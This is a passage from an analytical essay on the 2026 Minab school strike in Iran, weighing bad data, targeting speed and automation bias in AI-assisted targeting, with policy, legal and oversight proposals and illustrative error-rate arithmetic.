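| Maven cut list work from hours to minutes | Unnamed officials, and Cooper in general terms | Plausible, with no published timings |
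| No civilian-harm staff reviewed the site | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg | Specific, but from one investigation |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg | The least certain, since nobody has said how many staff or why |

### The UN findings and the American response

On 17 September the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike, which it called an indiscriminate attack, was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts found no sign of military use of the school and concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. They thought the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse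 than negligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated data couldn't be "boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The White House replied that the Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Council. The Pentagon declined to comment. President Trump had said in the summer that he didn't think the United States was responsible.

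One of the mission's findings is hard to reconcile with what the officials Bloomberg cited said. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials said the building was targeted because an old record listed it as a naval facility. Both could be true if a report about the commander made a site already in the database more urgent. But if his supposed presence was the main reason for the strike, someone must have judged a much more recent report. The age of the database would then matter less, and it would be important to know whether that report referred to the school or to the base next door.

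### Would bad data have been enough?

Palantir's defenders can say that officers who trusted the faulty database would have hit the school even without Maven's AI. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports their argument. US aircraft were trying to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such mistakes still had the embassy at its old address.

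But a wrong entry does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the Minab entry had been wrong for about a decade. The number of wrong strikes depends on the number of targets, the share of entries that are wrong, and the share of those errors that checks miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign draws its targets from such a database:

| Targets | Entries that are wrong | Errors that checks catch | Expected wrong strikes |
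|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 |

With the same database, a campaign with five times as many targets produces five times as many mistakes, and weaker checks multiply that number again. So even if the strike would not have happened without bad data, bad data may not fully explain it. If Maven made it practical to prepare 1,000 targets instead of 200, it raised the risk even if it never altered a record. Better data would reduce errors however fast targets are prepared, which is the strongest argument for fixing MIDB first.

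### Did speed remove the check?

Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for a massive first day left less time to finalise targets. But a slower staff would not necessarily have noticed the playground. Maven saved time on preparing target lists, which included assessing how targets fitted the operation's objectives. Staff could have spent that time on whether striking the Guard's navy served those objectives without asking whether one building still belonged to the navy. Earlier reviews, conducted over several years without the pressure of a war, hadn't corrected the record either.

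A useful check could also have been quick. If one person needs five minutes to compare a target with a recent image and a public map, 1,000 targets take about 83 hours. Ten people, the size of Centcom's civilian-harm team before the cuts, could do that in a long working day, while one person would need about two weeks. Five minutes wouldn't expose a well-hidden mistake, but this school operated openly and had a playground visible in satellite images.

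The United States chose when to start the war, and the school was a fixed site, so staff could have checked it weeks earlier even if they had to rush the rest of the target list. Time pressure is a better excuse for errors about mobile targets such as missile launchers. The decision to leave out the civilian-harm staff may have mattered more in this case than the pace, although that decision would have been harder to defend without the pressure to hurry.

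### Did staff expect the software to catch it?

If personnel stopped looking for old data because they thought Maven would flag it, they made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission. This explanation is the most damaging to the case for replacement because it would mean that the software's presence had weakened human approval. Personnel would have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, even though the tool wasn't designed to check the data.

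The evidence is weak, though. The officials spoke of "some" personnel and didn't say whether any of them had handled the Minab file. People under investigation also have a reason to say they trusted the system, because otherwise they would have to admit that they didn't look. Even if they are telling the truth, they might not have checked the imagery had they known Maven wouldn't. The reviewers who passed the site in earlier years may not have expected Maven to check it.

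Palantir's new checks show that software can look for this kind of problem, but not that staff were reasonable to expect it to do so beforehand. The checks could also make personnel rely more on Maven to flag old data, since it will now sometimes do so. A record that was wrong in every connected database might pass the new checks as easily as the old ones.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

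All three explanations could be partly true, but they would require different remedies. The military probably has most of the records needed to assess them.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Strike plans for Iran from before Maven | If the school was already on them, bad data was enough to make it a target. |
| The vetting file, if there is one | If the agencies vetted the site without time pressure and passed it, slowing down wouldn't have helped. |
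| Logs of who opened the file, for how long, and with which images | These would show whether staff misread a picture of a school or never looked at one. |
| Error rates for targets approved early and in the final rush | More errors in the rush would support the speed explanation. |
| Training material and messages about Maven | These could show whether anyone told staff that it checked for old data. |
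| Checks on targets handled outside Maven | If staff looked at dates there but not in Maven, they were relying on the software. |

The error rates would be particularly useful, because one strike can't show how often Centcom was wrong. If the school was the only mistake among 1,000 targets, the database was better than its reputation. But a full audit might find 20 more mistakes that nobody had heard about because most of them hit empty buildings.

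Centcom could also run an experiment in which it gives targeting staff old files with planted errors, varies the time they have, and tells half of them that software has already checked how old the data is. If that half caught fewer errors than the others did in the same amount of time, the difference would directly measure the effect of trust in the software.

Whether the Pentagon's report contains any of this depends partly on politics. In June senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In October his advisers told some Pentagon personnel that it would not come out before the midterm elections, sources told Bloomberg (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Both the House and Senate defence bills contained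 language forcing its release to Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers, and Adam Smith, their senior member on the House Armed Services Committee, promised vigorous oversight of the department (Dunlop and Acayan, *Pressure mounts on US defense chief after Republican election rout*). By comparison, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details within a month.

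### The analyst's note

The 2019 note supports both sides of the argument about replacing analysts. An analyst noticed what the database did not record, and no published account credits software with detecting it before the strike. But other people then reviewed the site and left the record unchanged. A program that searched every system for mentions of each target could have shown the note to a targeting officer within seconds, even seven years after it was written.

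Such a program would need access to the tool where the analyst wrote the note. Connecting the databases, unlike adding a language model to Maven, would provide that access, and simple software could then match the note to the target. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps, and people to review anything that looks wrong. That would replace some tedious searching, but someone would still need to decide whether a painted wall indicates a school.

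The case gives little support for cutting the analysts who do that work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts. If there had been fewer analysts in 2019, the note might not have existed for software to find.

More analysts wouldn't have been enough either, because the analyst who objected apparently had no way to make anyone act on the objection. In Belgrade, too, an intelligence officer had doubted the target, but his doubts didn't lead anyone to stop the strike. The Minab note would have been far more useful if it had blocked the entry in the target database until somebody answered it. An agency could let an analyst or a program block entries, but if a program flagged thousands of them, people would still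 have to resolve each one.

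## What human review would have to achieve

An officer who resolves a blocked entry or approves a target is a real check only if her answer depends on whether something is wrong. If she would sign a good folder and a bad one alike, her signature shows who is responsible but prevents nothing. Her answer can depend on the folder's quality only under four conditions:

1. Time. She can read what she needs before the decision takes effect.
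2. Access. She can open the underlying evidence, such as the source record that names the truck driver.
3. Competence. She can tell what that evidence is worth, and notice what it lacks.
4. Authority. She can refuse, or ask for more, without being penalised for it.

If a reviewer lacks one of these, the other three can be useless. An expert can spend an hour on a summary and still miss a driver it omits. Even if she finds him, she may sign anyway if she expects her commander to hold a refusal against her.

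A headquarters can unintentionally undermine the fourth condition by requiring written reasons only for refusals. Hegseth signed a memo in September to speed up the supply of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. That is a reasonable way to keep offices from delaying urgent equipment requests, but in targeting, approvals should require a signed explanation too.

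The number of folders a reviewer sends back is a useful test of her review. If 2 percent of 1,000 folders contain a serious error and she catches 60 percent of them, she should send back about 12. If she has sent back none, either the software performs much better than it did in testing or she isn't really checking.

### Missed errors and minutes per target

The calculation used for the Minab database also works for a tool's output:

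undetected errors = items × error rate × (1 − share caught)

| Situation | Targets | Error rate | Share caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present tool | 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 8 |
| Better tool, reviewers relax | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 8 |
| Better tool, reviewers stay alert | 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 4 |
| Better tool, alert reviewers, twice the targets | 2,000 | 1% | 60% | 8 |

In the second row, reviewers become so much less careful that they cancel out the whole benefit of the better tool. That takes a steep fall, from 60 to 20 percent, and any smaller fall would still leave fewer than 8 errors. The last row may be the more likely way to lose the benefit, because a headquarters that can process more targets will be tempted to do so.

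More targets also leave less time for each review. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, if nobody takes a break. Having a second person read every folder would halve the time for each reading.

The reviewers could instead spend an hour on each of the 200 targets that look riskiest, leaving three minutes for each of the other 800. Suppose they catch 90 percent of errors in an hour and 30 percent in three minutes. If 10 of the 20 errors are in the risky group, the reviewers miss 1 there and 7 elsewhere, which is still 8 in total. If 15 are in the risky group, they miss about 5. Sorting the targets therefore helps only if most of the errors are where the staff expect them. A fixed site with a long-standing military label, like the one in Minab, could easily have ended up in the three-minute group.

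These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real campaign. Staffs prepare many fixed targets months or years before a war, so the 14.4 minutes may cover only a final review after much longer work. For those targets, the last reviewer mainly needs to check what has changed since the previous review.

### The duty to verify

International law already requires some checking. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target isn't civilian. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the rule as customary law, which can bind states that haven't joined a treaty. It adds that the United States applies a good-faith standard, under which an attack is lawful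 if those responsible reasonably and honestly believed, on the information they had, that the target was lawful.

What is feasible depends on the time, resources and circumstances. Just Security argues that the rule requires at least reasonably current data, and that using years-old data on a fixed site is hard to reconcile with the rule when public imagery shows civilian use.

Software could make this duty more demanding. If a program can search every connected database for a site in seconds, a force will struggle to claim that the search wasn't feasible. A commander who chooses to hit 1,000 targets on the first day has also created part of the time shortage. But the law sets no minimum time for review, so lawyers will disagree about how much that choice counts against the commander.

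The good-faith standard makes access to the evidence important. An officer who reads a summary that omits the farm workers may honestly believe that the sheds are purely military, but whether her belief is reasonable depends partly on whether she could have opened the file. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an object normally used for civilian purposes counts as civilian in case of doubt. This rule might well cover a row of sheds outside a town, so a summary that drops "probably" may also hide a doubt that matters legally.

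Military lawyers also review US targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the outdated record wouldn't have exposed the basic mistake at Minab. Additional reviewers don't necessarily catch more errors. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60 percent of errors will together catch 84 percent, but if both rely on the same faulty summary, the second may add almost nothing.

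Someone who approves without checking also takes a personal risk. According to Just Security, a war-crimes prosecution over Minab is unlikely without evidence of intent, but a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law, which can rest on negligence, is more realistic. An officer in a quasi-automated headquarters therefore has a selfish reason to insist on time and access, although if she was denied them, a court would presumably also consider who was responsible.

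### What current policy covers

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2023. According to the Pentagon's official summary, weapon systems must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have performed well under realistic conditions. Those requirements concern weapon systems, and software that drafts a target folder doesn't fire anything. A missile that flies to coordinates approved by an officer hasn't chosen its own target. A force could therefore apparently follow the directive while software produced the whole plan and people only signed it.

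The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, fits planning software better because it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't set a minimum time for review or guarantee reviewers access to the evidence.

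In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still couldn't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

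The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders new testing methods and a training curriculum. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Software can meet that definition even if the officer monitoring it has only 45 seconds per target. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about censorship, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not the verification of targets.

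The Pentagon hasn't published its new targeting doctrine, which dates from April and envisions AI taking the first step while people monitor it. Bloomberg reviewed the text for an article that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be true today even if the doctrine is preparing for autonomous systems.

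The Pentagon also appears to have few people to carry out its existing policies. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps educate staff about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but without monitoring, nobody can know the error rate in the formula above.

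The Pentagon has a clearer rule for software developers. Guidance that took effect on 8 September treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must go through the same or similar review as code written by a person, and teams must record which models and versions they used. A headquarters could likewise treat AI-generated assessments as unverified until someone has compared them with the sources. This would be harder than checking code, because reviewers can't test an assessment of what is in the sheds by running it.

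### Safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is to have the reviewer write down her own estimate before she sees the tool's. Suppose an analyst answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the software answers 95 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions they will disagree 23 times, with the software wrong in 4 of those cases and the analyst in 19. Both will be wrong only once, so four of the software's five mistakes will show up as disagreements.

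This takes a lot of work, because the analyst has to do the whole job and somebody then has to settle 23 disputes, and the software is right in most of them. It makes sense for the few questions that decide a plan, but probably not for every folder. It also fails if the same decoy fools both the analyst and the software. The West Point cadets answered before they saw the advice, but we can't tell from that experiment how much the order helped, because no group saw the advice first.

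It takes less work to give each record an expiry date, after which the software won't let it support a strike until someone confirms it again. This flags old data without relying on anyone to look for it. A database of 10,000 sites with a two-year limit would need 5,000 checks a year. At half an hour each, that is 2,500 hours, or between one and two full-time posts. The limit should depend on the subject, since a bridge stays in place for decades and a convoy may move within an hour. Reviewers might start renewing records without checking them. To prevent that, the software could require a new image and a sentence on what it shows, although the reviewer could still misread the image.

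The agency can measure the reviewers themselves with seeded errors. It plants known mistakes in the queue and counts how many each person catches, much as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. It can also plant omissions, for example by deleting the farm workers from a summary. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured rate of 60 percent, but with so few errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 percent. Planting errors takes skilled work, and the results cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. The software also has to remove each planted error as soon as the reviewer has made a decision, so that no fake target reaches a pilot.

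Audits can find mistakes that nobody anticipated. In a sampling audit, a second team redoes a random selection of approved items from the original reports. If 8 of 1,000 approved targets are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a one in three chance of including any of them. A sample of 300 has a 94 percent chance, but it would take 900 hours at three hours per item. An audit must finish before a strike to prevent it, though a later one can still improve the next campaign. The auditors should work without the tool's summary, or they may repeat its omissions.

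Drills without the tool show whether a staff can still work when the network fails or the software is wrong. Drilling for one working day a month takes about 5 percent of everyone's time, or the equivalent of one post in a team of 20 analysts. Commanders will be tempted to cancel the drills in busy periods, and the drills will reveal little if staff get an easy scenario and a week's notice.

An office that cuts staff to the minimum won't have time for this review, so some of the time that AI saves on drafting has to go into checking. Agencies that count the posts they can remove but not the hours needed for checking will overestimate the savings.

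### Where future reviewers come from

Junior analysts traditionally learn to judge sources by sorting reports and writing first drafts, the tasks that software takes over most easily. Someone who has only read finished assessments may not know that two informants can both be getting their information from the same truck driver.

The loss would be slow and easy to miss. Suppose an office has ten experienced reviewers, and each year two people who learned the job with the tool replace two who leave. After three years, up to six of the ten may never have written an assessment from raw reports. In the first year, the reviewers would do very well on a test, and the office might cut more junior posts because of the results.

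Supporters of automation reasonably reply that tedious work was never an efficient way to learn. In the time she would otherwise spend on routine translations, a trainee could practise on 200 old cases with known outcomes and get feedback on each one. She might well learn faster. But someone has to fund this training, whereas the old kind was a by-product of work the office needed anyway.

Sampling audits could provide some of the same practice. Junior analysts could redo the selected assessments from the sources, and a senior analyst could look into every difference. Many of the differences would come from the trainees' mistakes, so this would take the senior analyst longer than doing the audit alone, but the same hours would both produce the audit's measurement and train an analyst.

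### Dependence on a supplier

A headquarters can also lose access to its AI model. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 26 February Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

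The order came a week into the war against Iran, in which US forces were using Claude. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that the 180 days ended on 2 September, but that a government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish by 30 September.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government was retaliating for the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic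 might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considers authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The September ruling still stood then, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence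 work.

Whoever is right about the law, both sides' actions show the risk of dependence. A supplier can restrict what its model does, and a government can ban a model its own staff rely on. Either way, the planning staff would have to test a replacement. To estimate a 1 percent error rate to within half a percentage point, they would have to check about 1,500 of the new model's outputs. At half an hour each, that would occupy five analysts for nearly four weeks.

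Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to use several suppliers and secure their access, and blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It also requires guarantees that no company can materially change a system without the government's approval, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

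Having several suppliers would make it easier to replace one, and different models are less likely to share blind spots. But each supplier that is excluded leaves fewer to choose from, and an office has to test every model it keeps ready. An office that lacks the resources to test a second model should at least make sure its staff can do the most important work by hand.

### When delay costs lives

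The most serious objection to all these checks is that people can die while reviewers read. A brigade may cross a river before planners finish comparing options, or a launcher spotted at noon may fire at one o'clock. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. That principle is also sound for planning, which the memo doesn't cover.

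In an example with invented numbers, reviewers spend an hour checking a suspected launcher before a strike. The identification has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and a mistaken strike would kill ten civilians on average. A review that catches 60 percent of such mistakes saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 lives on average. If a real launcher has a 10 percent chance of firing within the hour and killing five people, waiting loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.475 lives on average, so the review does more harm than good. If the target is instead a row of sheds that will still be there tomorrow, waiting an hour does almost no harm and the review is clearly worth doing.

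The calculation can't be used to determine what is lawful, because the duty to verify remains even when waiting is dangerous, although the time available affects what is feasible. The inputs are also open to abuse, since officers who want to strike will tend to overestimate the danger of waiting, and the civilians who would be harmed by a mistake have no one to represent them. A headquarters could guard against this by setting the rules for each type of target before the fighting starts and later comparing its estimates with what happened.

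Analysts can also do much of the work before a launcher appears. They could map the schools, clinics and homes in areas where launchers are likely to appear and keep the map current. The reviewer would then only need to check whether a reported launcher really was one and whether anyone had moved in nearby since the last update. That takes minutes instead of an hour, but analysts have to do the mapping in peacetime, when their posts are easiest to cut.
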